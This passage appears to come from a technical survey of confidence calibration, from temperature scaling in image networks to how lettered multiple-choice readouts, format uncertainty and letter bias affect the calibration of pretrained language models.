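Another reason a T below 1 is risky under shift is that it removes underconfidence that would offset a fall in accuracy. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested EVA, a recent image network that is underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling corrects this by raising its confidence. On corrupted photographs, accuracy falls faster than confidence, so the unscaled model becomes less underconfident and better calibrated, while the scaled model becomes overconfident. Scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

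Even with the right classes and representative data, a single T cannot correct both overconfidence on some inputs and underconfidence on others. Suppose a model has confidence 0.88 on every question in two equally large groups, and is right on 78% of the first group and 98% of the second. Average confidence equals average accuracy, so the fitted T is about 1 and has almost no effect. ECE over the pooled data is zero, although the model is overconfident by 0.10 on the first group and underconfident by 0.10 on the second.

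*Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of language models built to output probabilities for decisions. Before scaling, the smallest model was overconfident by 3.0 percentage points on general decisions and calibrated on average on medical ones. Scaling with a single temperature reduced the general overconfidence to 1.4 points but made the model underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 points on financial ones. The pooled ECE was 0.28%, although every domain had an ECE of at least 1.1% and one reached 4.0%.

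One remedy is to let the temperature vary. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) treat each type and severity of image corruption as a separate domain. They fit a T for each domain, then train a linear regression to predict T from the network's internal features of an image. For the image network BiT, the average ECE within domains was 6.93% without scaling, 6.99% with one temperature for all domains, and 3.86% with predicted temperatures. The method needs domain labels on the held-out data used for fitting, but not on new images.

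This problem can arise even when the groups aren't visible in the data. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) studies networks that fit their training labels perfectly, and finds that temperature scaling works less well as class overlap or label noise increases. Such a network can be very confident both where the classes are easy to separate and where the true odds are close to even. A T large enough to correct the overconfidence in the second region makes the network underconfident in the first.

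### Later findings

Not all accurate networks are overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 180 image models from 16 families. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, two recent designs without the convolutional layers of older image networks, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. They remained better calibrated after the researchers fitted a separate temperature to every model, so general over- or underconfidence did not fully explain their advantage.

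The amount of training data did not explain the difference. For one version of BiT, scaled ECE was between 0.018 and 0.019 whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Within most families, larger models were somewhat worse calibrated on ordinary test images, but this trend reversed for most families when the images were heavily corrupted. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they did not isolate its effect.

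Hekler and colleagues found that three newer networks, including EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas the previous generation had been overconfident. Another of the three, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. A single temperature could therefore still remove most of the error of an underconfident network on data similar to its training data.

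The amount of error that temperature scaling removes is harder to measure than these figures suggest. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only understate calibration error. They applied Platt scaling to the top-class confidence of an ImageNet model and measured the result on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. Temperature scaling has the same problem because it also produces a continuous range of confidences. Guo and colleagues also used 15 bins, so their figures probably understate the error of the scaled models, though hardly by enough to account for the fall from 16.53% to 1.26%.

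Kumar and colleagues propose sorting the confidences into bins after scaling and replacing each one with the average for its bin. The model then outputs only a limited number of different confidences, so with enough test data it is possible to measure how often predictions at each confidence are right. Measuring with more bins instead would add noise. Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins could determine whether more accurate versions of BiT appeared better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones.

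There are theoretical reasons to expect temperature scaling to do worse than it does. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, consider a simple two-class classifier whose inputs are normally distributed, with a different mean and variance for each class. The ideal correction replaces the logit z with az² + bz + c. Temperature scaling has only the middle term, so it can't be exactly right even here. Their alternative starts with temperature scaling and then fits a full matrix, with penalties that keep the extra parameters small when held-out data are scarce. They report substantial gains over older versions of temperature, vector and matrix scaling.

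The extra flexibility removes the guarantee that accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes a predicted class. In Platt scaling, for example, setting a = 1 and b = −0.5 turns a logit of 0.2 into −0.3, so the added constant switches the prediction to the other class. A more flexible method that preserves every prediction has to be nonlinear, for example by computing a different temperature for each input. Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why a single temperature works as well as it does.

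## Using a language model as a multiple-choice classifier

To use expected calibration error and temperature scaling on a language model's answers, researchers had to supply the fixed list of answers themselves. At first they gave the model a new output layer for each task. Later they had it score the text of each candidate answer. Eventually, the standard method became labeling the options with letters in the prompt and reading the model's probability for each letter.

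### The first transfers

The simplest way to turn a language model into a classifier is to replace its final layer with one that produces one logit per label or candidate, then fine-tune the model. Temperature scaling and expected calibration error then apply exactly as they do to an image network. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested this kind of classifier using BERT and RoBERTa, two models of 110 million parameters pretrained to fill in missing words.

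The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible. On test data from the same source as the training data, ECE was between 1.8% and 2.7%. Temperature scaling, with T between 0.99 and 1.39, reduced ECE to between 0.8% and 1.1%.

Calibration was worse on data from other sources, as it is for image networks on corrupted photographs. RoBERTa, trained on the continuation task with a dataset called SWAG, had an ECE of 11.9% on HellaSwag, a harder, related dataset that exploits the weaknesses of pretrained models. The temperature fitted on SWAG was 1.10, which reduced this only to 11.2%. The best temperature for HellaSwag would have been 2.77. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 0.9 for the right label instead of 1, gave an ECE of 2.1% on HellaSwag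 but raised the ECE on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, kept the vocabulary layer and used models that generate text, mainly T5 and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. They gave the model a question with its options and computed the probability that it would generate each option in full, by multiplying the probability of each of the option's tokens given the tokens before it. They then rescaled these products to sum to one across the options.

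UnifiedQA did poorly on MMLU, with an accuracy of 43.7% and an ECE of 0.222. Jiang and colleagues pooled all the options when computing ECE, which roughly halves it on four-option questions. At this accuracy, a model that gave every answer it chose a probability of 100% would have had an ECE of only 0.28, so UnifiedQA's ECE was not far from the worst possible for an overconfident model.

Fine-tuning UnifiedQA to separate the right option from the others reduced its ECE on MMLU to 0.144, and temperature scaling then reduced it to 0.075, with almost no change in accuracy. The temperature was fitted on other datasets and did not transfer perfectly. In a test that combined several corrections, the fitted T was 1.35, but the best value for the test questions was 1.13. Large base models later needed much less correction, but by then researchers had also changed how they read the model's answer.

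### Scoring the full text of an option

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows the problem with scoring full text. UnifiedQA gave the right answer to a question, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When they replaced that word with "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A language model divides its probability among all possible strings, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. Their example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. Suppose it gives "bathtub" 0.60, "whirlpool bath" 0.02 and "puddle" 0.03. The model has put at least 62% on some kind of bath. If "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" are the only options, rescaling them to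 sum to 1 gives 0.40 and 0.60, and the model appears to choose the puddle with 60% confidence. Temperature scaling cannot correct this choice because it never changes the order of the options.

A second problem is that longer options tend to score lower, because each token multiplies the score by a probability below 1. Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a score of 0.125, and six give 0.016. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens, which gives these two options the same score.

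Holtzman and colleagues propose a different remedy, which also targets rare wordings. They divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the neutral text is just "because". An unusual phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels. They tested all three scores on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, with these accuracies:

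| Score | OpenBookQA (science) | HellaSwag (continuations) | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 33.2% | 57.6% | 73.5% |
| Average log-probability per token | 43.8% | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| Ratio to the neutral text | 58.0% | 53.5% | 63.3% |

Each score is best on one dataset, and the gaps reach 25 points. The two corrections also make calibration harder to interpret, because neither produces a probability. The ratio can exceed 1, and the average describes a typical token of the answer instead of the whole answer. These scores can be rescaled to sum to one and treated as confidences, but pretraining gives no reason to expect them to match the share of right answers.

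Competition between wordings may also explain less than Holtzman and colleagues suggest. They tested it on COPA, a set of two-option questions about cause and effect, by swapping the two halves of each sentence. The model then scores the same closing text after each option, so the options' wordings can't compete. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, plain probability did only 0.7 points better on the swapped questions than on the originals. On the originals, the ratio beat plain probability by 2.9 points. The swapped sentences are less natural, which may hide some of the effect, but the ratio probably corrects other things as well.

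Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, bound the probability lost to other wordings without needing to know every synonym. They add up the probabilities of the listed options, and whatever is missing from 1 is the most that other wordings could have taken. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is missing. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach just 0.45, and the prediction would not change. The missing probability also limits the error in confidence. Rescaling the two options to sum to 1 gives "whirlpool bath" 0.61, and counting the missing wordings would put it between 0.55 and 0.65.

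### Reading the option letters

Letters remove both problems. Each answer is now a single token, so all the options have the same length and only one accepted wording. Kadavath and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect better calibration from lettered options. The prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Neptune
Answer:
```

Software reads the next-token probabilities of the four letters and divides each by their sum. Suppose the results are as follows.

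| Next token | Probability | Rescaled to the letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All other tokens | 0.40 | – |

The prediction is B, which has the largest probability, and the confidence is 0.70. Rescaling discards the 0.40 of probability outside the letters, which covers replies that begin in some other way, such as "Mercury", "The" or a line break.

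Applying softmax to the logits of the four letters alone gives the same rescaled values. This makes the language model a classifier with K = 4, so temperature scaling works as before. At T = 2, the four probabilities become 0.26, 0.49, 0.15 and 0.11, and the prediction is still B. Without rescaling, a T above 1 would usually also move probability from the letters to the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary.

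The strings "A" and " A", with a leading space, are usually different tokens. If the software reads the probabilities of the wrong versions, it may get four tiny values that have little to do with the model's answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the answer options in the prompt keeps nearly all the probability on those options. With lettered options and one solved example in the prompt, the total probability on the options was close to 100% for all six models they tested. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised this total from about zero to 67% on average, and adding the question raised it by only about three more points.

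Higher probability on the letters did not always bring higher accuracy. Two of the six models, a smaller GPT-3 model and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options. To answer with a letter, a model has to work out the answer and then match it to its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this second step symbol binding. It found that models differ greatly in how well they do it, and that those that do it well are usually much more accurate with letters than with full text. A model can therefore know that corn is yellow and still give the wrong letter, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out.

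Which scoring method works better also depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared letters with full-text scoring in 22 newer models, without solved examples. Full-text scoring used the average log-probability per token, and the prompt did not show the options. On MMLU, average accuracy was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with full text. Many MMLU questions make no sense without the list of options, such as those that ask "which of the following" or offer "none of the above". On HellaSwag, full text did better, with 70.8% against 34.4% for letters, where guessing would give 25%. Choosing how a story continues is close to what pretraining teaches, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the lettered format gets in the way. Adding solved examples narrowed the gap, but even ten often did not close it. A calibration score from lettered HellaSwag questions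 may therefore measure how well a model handles the format more than how well it judges continuations.

### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

In the planet example, the model is unsure of two things at once: which option is right, and whether to begin its reply with a letter. He and colleagues call these answer uncertainty and format uncertainty, and separate them as

p(y | x) = p(y | x, F) × p(F | x),

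where x is the prompt, y is a reply such as "B", and F is the format in which the reply starts directly with a letter. The equation holds if every reply has exactly one format. Here p(F | x) is the sum of the letter probabilities, 0.60, and p(y | x, F) is the rescaled probability of B, 0.70. Their product is the 0.42 that the model gives to B among all tokens.

He and colleagues use the unrescaled value as confidence, so a model that seldom starts its answer with an option letter appears underconfident. Suppose a base model gives many answers like this one and gets 70% of them right. Its rescaled confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its unrescaled confidence of 0.42 is too low by 0.28, entirely because of the answer format.

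Solved examples in the prompt, usually called few-shot examples, show the model how to reply. If five examples raise p(F | x) to 0.98 without changing the answer uncertainty, the unrescaled confidence rises to 0.69 and the gap nearly disappears. He et al. saw this pattern on MMLU with the base versions of Llama, Meta's open model family. Without examples, the answer letters had a low total probability and the models were underconfident. With five examples, the total rose and ECE fell clearly.

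They also tried a simpler fix, labelling the options "(A)", "(B)" and so on and ending the prompt with an opening bracket. A letter is then almost the only natural continuation, so the format is settled before the model answers, and the difference in ECE between zero and five examples became much smaller. The bracket also helps distinguish the label "A" from the English article. Without it, some of the token's probability may belong to replies such as "A planet's year depends on…", which do not choose option A. This is less likely after an opening bracket, because few ordinary replies begin with one.

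Rescaling the four letter probabilities to sum to 1 removes format uncertainty without any examples, but the result is only as reliable as those probabilities. If they total 0.01 before rescaling, the confidence depends on ratios between very unlikely tokens, and Holtzman and colleagues note that softmax probabilities are poorly calibrated in that range. Studies that rescale should therefore also report the total before rescaling.

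### Letter and position bias

Rescaling leaves in place any bias a model has toward particular answer letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter the correct answer to 250 of them. Llama 30B chose A on 34.6% of the questions and D on 15.8%. GPT-3.5 chose C on 32.3% and D on 19.6%.

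The bias can change a benchmark score considerably. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when Zheng and colleagues moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. The accuracy of the larger and newer Llama 2 70B varied less, between 61.5% and 68.6%. Zheng and colleagues found some bias across the 20 models they tested, but the models did not consistently favour the same letter, even when they had the same training data.

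A preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for the first option in the list. To tell which, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might mark the third option, and in another test removed them. They grouped questions by the letter of the right answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so the letters caused most of the bias. For some other models, including Llama 30B, a clear bias remained without letters. The test is less reliable for open models, because without letters the researchers had to score the full text of the options, which has its own problems.

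Printing the options in several orders cancels much of the bias. With four options, the software rotates the list so that each option appears once under each letter, and averages the probabilities each option receives. This takes four runs per question. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues estimate the bias from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and apply it to the rest. They assume that

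observed probability ∝ letter bias × probability of the option's content.

Suppose the bias is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, and a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B, and 0.1 each to C and D. Dividing each probability by its letter's bias and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.33, 0.40, 0.13 and 0.13. The prediction changes from A to B, and the confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

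Temperature scaling cannot remove a bias that multiplies an option's probability, because such a bias adds a constant to the option's logit, and dividing by T only rescales that constant along with the rest of the logit. The added constants in vector scaling could remove the bias, but fitting them requires labelled data, which the method of Zheng and colleagues does not need.

In 2021 Zhao and colleagues introduced a related method called "contextual calibration", which Holtzman and colleagues also describe. It gives the model an input with no content, measures how likely the model rates each label, and adjusts the scores so that all labels are equally likely for that input. Despite its name, the method corrects bias towards particular labels, not miscalibration. It doesn't use how often the model is right, so it can improve accuracy and still leave the model overconfident.

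### First tokens and written answers

An instruction-tuned model often starts its reply with "Sure" or a restatement of the question and gives its choice later. The letter readout still returns the most probable letter at the first position, but the model may go on to write a different one.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token answers with written answers in six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They told the models to reply with a single letter and used a trained classifier to extract the choice from the written reply. On MMLU, the two answers differed on 9% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 41.0% using its written answers and 34.9% using its first tokens. For the three Mistral models, the two accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, even though up to 15%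 of the answers differed.

The mismatch was worse on survey questions about public issues, where it reached 66% for Llama 2 7B. Refusals to answer accounted for much, but not all, of the mismatch. An example in the prompt could also bias the first-token method. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the method recorded C as Llama 2 70B's choice about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

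*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed. The exception was a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers mostly agreed, where both methods were about equally stable. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and the mismatch was smaller in larger Llama 2 models, so it may also be smaller in current models that follow instructions better.

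The mismatch between the letter probabilities and the model's usual replies is partly due to uncertainty about format. If a model nearly always starts with "Sure", the letter probabilities at the first position describe replies it would seldom write. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoid this by starting the model's reply with "Answer:" and reading the letter probabilities after that. These probabilities apply to replies that begin this way, but a user would usually see a reply that begins differently. If the model normally reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities are also read too early to reflect that reasoning. How well the letter probabilities are calibrated therefore doesn't settle how far the user should trust the final answer.

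## Calibration of pretrained models on multiple choice

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of large base models needed no correction to serve as confidences on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. By their account, earlier studies of question answering had typically found that language models did need such correction. Later tests of other base models mostly found the same as Kadavath and colleagues. The exceptions usually depend on the prompt, how the researchers read the answer, or the kind of question.

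### Model size, examples and format

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each of which Anthropic had pretrained on 850 billion tokens. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests written by many research groups, along with MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), QuALITY (understanding of long passages) and LogiQA (logic problems). Each prompt labeled the options with bracketed letters, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter.

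The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench and on all four other benchmarks, including LogiQA, which is difficult for language models. Good calibration therefore did not require high accuracy. Accuracy and ECE had no noticeable correlation across the BIG-bench tasks.

Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. Calibration was typically good without any solved examples in the prompt, and adding five improved it further. These examples were drawn at random from the test itself, from the same task as the question for BIG-bench and from any subject for MMLU.

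Calibration also depended on the format. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, which lists each option after the word "choice", without a letter, and requires the model to write out its answer in full. This would be expected if different wordings of an answer compete for probability.

### "None of the above" and true/false questions

A model can answer a multiple-choice question just by comparing the options with each other. To test whether it could also judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, the new option is right about a quarter of the time.

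When Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and the probabilities for that option became much less reliable. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it, and the bias persisted with both five and 20 solved examples. The replacement makes some questions ambiguous, but they consider it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU.

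A bias of this kind can turn a weak preference into high confidence. Suppose "none of the above" is correct, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.10. If the model rates one of the three wrong options as three times as likely as each of the other two, they get 0.54, 0.18 and 0.18. The model then has a confidence of 0.54 in an answer it might have rated as unlikely if shown that answer alone.

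The true/false format asks about one answer at a time. Kadavath and colleagues took the right answer to each question and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and put each in its own prompt:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
Proposed Answer: Mercury
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

On BIG-bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated in this format, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Half of the proposed answers are true by construction, so a model could get an ECE of zero by always reporting 50%. This model's probabilities instead extended to both ends of the scale.

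The true/false result suggests that an inability to judge single answers doesn't fully explain why models have trouble with "none of the above". To choose that option, a model has to combine its judgements of the other three answers into one and attach the result to a phrase that contains no information about the subject.

### GPT-3 on MMLU

Two years earlier, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, had called GPT-3 "uncalibrated". The paper also used lettered options and next-token probabilities. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's average confidence in a subject was only weakly related to its accuracy there, and the two differed by up to 24 percentage points. On elementary mathematics, the root-mean-square calibration error was 19.4%. Adding solved examples improved calibration only somewhat.

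The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues pooled the MMLU questions, while the earlier paper compared confidence and accuracy within each of the 57 subjects, which is a stricter test. With solved examples, GPT-3 averaged 44% accuracy, ranging from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy. If its confidence were 0.44 on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole benchmark but overconfident by 18 points in chemistry and underconfident by 25 in foreign policy.

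Small samples also inflate the largest gap. In a subject with 100 questions and a true accuracy of 40%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about five points. Across 57 such subjects, the largest error would be around 12 points, so noise could produce about half of the 24-point gap.

The rest probably reflects a real difference between the models. The largest GPT-3 had more parameters than any of Anthropic's models, but it answered only about 38% of MMLU questions correctly without examples, and the three smaller versions scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Kadavath and colleagues found that their least capable models were the worst calibrated, but neither study isolates the cause.

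### What solved examples change

He et al. attribute the underconfidence of base Llama models on MMLU to uncertainty about the reply format, most of which five solved examples removed. They therefore assume that base models in general already assign well-calibrated probabilities to the options once the reply format is clear. On this assumption, solved examples show the model how to reply and have little effect on which answer it favours.

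If so, examples should help calibration less when the format is not the problem. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports something like this for questions that GPT-3 answered in its own words. With two examples instead of 64, accuracy was 5.8 points lower but calibration was better. The remaining errors were mostly overconfidence. Calibration was also similar whether the examples came from the same dataset as the questions or a different one, which fits the idea that examples mainly show the form of a reply.

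The assumption is probably too strong. It does not explain why 20 examples failed to correct the bias against "none of the above", a case where the letter format was always clear.

### Variation between tasks

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions, with five solved examples per prompt. It found no general relationship between accuracy and calibration. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, which tests story continuations, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, which asks science questions.

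This is compatible with the gains in calibration with size that Kadavath and colleagues observed. Their four models had the same architecture and training setup and differed mainly in size, while the 30 models also differed in training data and method. The most accurate of the 30, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was instruction-tuned, so a trend across all of them mixes the effects of ability and further training. Liang and colleagues also note that the relationship depends on how they adapted a model to the task, including how they presented the options. The same model can have quite different confidences depending on whether they are computed from the full text of each option or from the probability of its letter.

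### Odds stated in the prompt

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, used "calibrated" in another sense, to mean that a model's next-word probabilities match the odds stated or implied in a short text. For example, one text describes a blind draw from a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and stops just before the colour. A calibrated model would give blue 49.7% and red 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave red 99.7%.

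The questions in this test have no right answers, so it does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Lovering and colleagues require the right probability for every prompt, which is much stricter than calibration in the usual sense, so a calibrated model could still fail. For example, a model could ignore the counts and give each colour 0.5. If the more common colour is named first as often as second, the first colour comes up half the time over many bags, and the model is perfectly calibrated. But for a bag with 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones, its probability for red is too low by 0.4.

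Their main results also concern chat models (instruction-tuned models), which they told to match the odds. On the marble problems and similar problems about colours, all 12 chat models did worse than a fixed rule that gives the more numerous colour a probability of 0.7. The best model's average distance from the correct probabilities was 0.30, compared with 0.15 for the rule.

The evidence on base models is less clear. On the colour problems, they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, and Lovering and colleagues consider calibration hard to interpret when this share is low. When asked instead for a random whole number from a short range, the base models put at least 82% of their probability on valid numbers. Their most likely number had an average probability of 28%, close to the 23% that an even spread would give, compared with 66% for chat models.

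On the colour problems, the eight base models still had a bias: their probabilities were less accurate when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a large sample of web text, which has nothing to do with the odds. The correlation between this imbalance and the error in the probabilities was between 0.55 and 0.71 for every model.

### Base models tested in 2025 and 2026

Newer base models are still well calibrated on lettered questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU without solved examples. Five had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.07, and the sixth, Gemma 3 27B, had an ECE of 0.10. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.06 despite being much less accurate, so larger models are not always better calibrated. A chart reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that OpenAI's pretrained GPT-4 was also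 well calibrated on multiple choice.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) points the same way.

 The letter probabilities were well calibrated for most models in that study, and the clear exceptions were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

The true/false format gives more mixed results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the six base models on each of the four options in turn, so one in four proposed answers was correct. The last row of the table shows a model that always outputs 25%.

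| Base model | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0.188 |

Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE of the six, but its Brier score only matches the constant forecast's, so its probabilities barely distinguished right options from wrong ones. Only Llama 3.1 70B combines a low ECE with a much better Brier score. The larger errors of the Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B may come from the lack of solved examples. When Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own written answers without examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%.

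Calibration also varies with the kind of question. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on four benchmarks with lettered answers. ECE was substantially higher on arithmetic word problems and on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, than on MMLU. A base model that must reply with a letter cannot work through a calculation first. Lower accuracy may explain some of the difference, because the less accurate a model is, the more overconfident it can be.

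The method of measuring confidence can affect calibration error more than the choice of model. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models name the purpose of a user's request in free text, and took confidence from the probabilities of the generated tokens. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.396. The same model had an ECE of 0.066 on MMLU, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. The tasks also differ, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

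### Why pretraining should produce calibration

Nobody trains a base model to be calibrated on exam questions. The usual explanation for why it happens anyway has four premises:

1. The log loss on the next token is a proper loss.
2. If a model's confidence does not match its accuracy, a simple remapping of its confidence would lower that loss.
3. Training finds such easy improvements.
4. The test questions resemble the training text.

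The first premise is a mathematical fact, but we can conclude little about real models from it alone, because they never reach the lowest possible loss. The second premise makes the argument useful because it applies to models that are far from perfect.

Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Treat each answer as simply right or wrong. The average log loss on these questions is

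−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

If the model changed every 0.7 to 0.6, the loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673.

The model needs no new knowledge for this improvement. It only has to replace one number with another.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, by Błasiok and colleagues, proves that for yes-or-no predictions under any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its confidence lowers its expected loss. If the model is calibrated, the event happens with probability v among cases with confidence v, so predicting v already minimizes the expected loss. If it is not calibrated, replacing each v with the actual frequency of the event among those cases lowers the expected loss.

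Real models are only approximately calibrated, so the paper also proves a version with error bounds. It considers only remappings that change gradually with confidence. Let g be the most that such a remapping can lower the Brier score, and let e be the smooth calibration error, a measure that, like smooth ECE, needs no bins. Then

e² ≤ g ≤ 2e.

If no gradual remapping of the model's probabilities can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0025, the calibration error is at most 0.05. A similar result holds for log loss. A model can therefore be well calibrated even when its loss is far above the minimum, as long as the excess loss comes from missing knowledge that remapping cannot supply.

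*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the same idea to language models with a single scaling factor, s. The probability of every response above some threshold is multiplied by s, and then all probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Let Q be the model's total probability for the responses above the threshold before scaling, averaged over prompts, and let P be how often the true response is among them. At s = 1, the slope of the expected log loss is Q − P, so a small change in s lowers the loss unless Q equals P. Comparing Q with P is a weaker test than ECE because it uses only one threshold, and errors on the same side of it can cancel.

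### Whether training finds the improvement

Minimising a proper loss does not produce calibration if the model cannot represent the remapping of its predictions that calibration requires. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a simple classifier that puts a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve. Their example has one input, x. Half the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half to class 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps, and the curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

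A deep network needs only a few extra layers to remap its confidence. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that developers of a leading model would already have added those layers if they noticeably lowered the loss. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, might also find the change without extra layers. For an idealised kind of training that minimises the Brier score plus a penalty for complexity, Błasiok and colleagues prove that if a remapping adds at most λ to the penalty, the trained model's smooth calibration error is at most √λ. It is still a hypothesis that ordinary training behaves like this.

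Temperature scaling is well suited to multiple-choice questions with lettered options because the logits of the letters already contain the model's confidence in its answer, and scaling can adjust them directly. For a longer answer, the model would have to predict its confidence in the whole answer before writing the first word.

The image classifiers of 2017 also minimised log loss, but they were overconfident. They went through a small training set many times, until they classified nearly every training image correctly. On those images, a confidence near 1 is well calibrated, so no remapping of the confidences would have lowered the training loss. This calibration did not carry over to new images, on which the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 was right only 72% of the time.

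Pretraining usually uses so much text that a language model sees most of it only once or a few times. Each passage is then close to new data when the model first predicts it, so lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues also point out that developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

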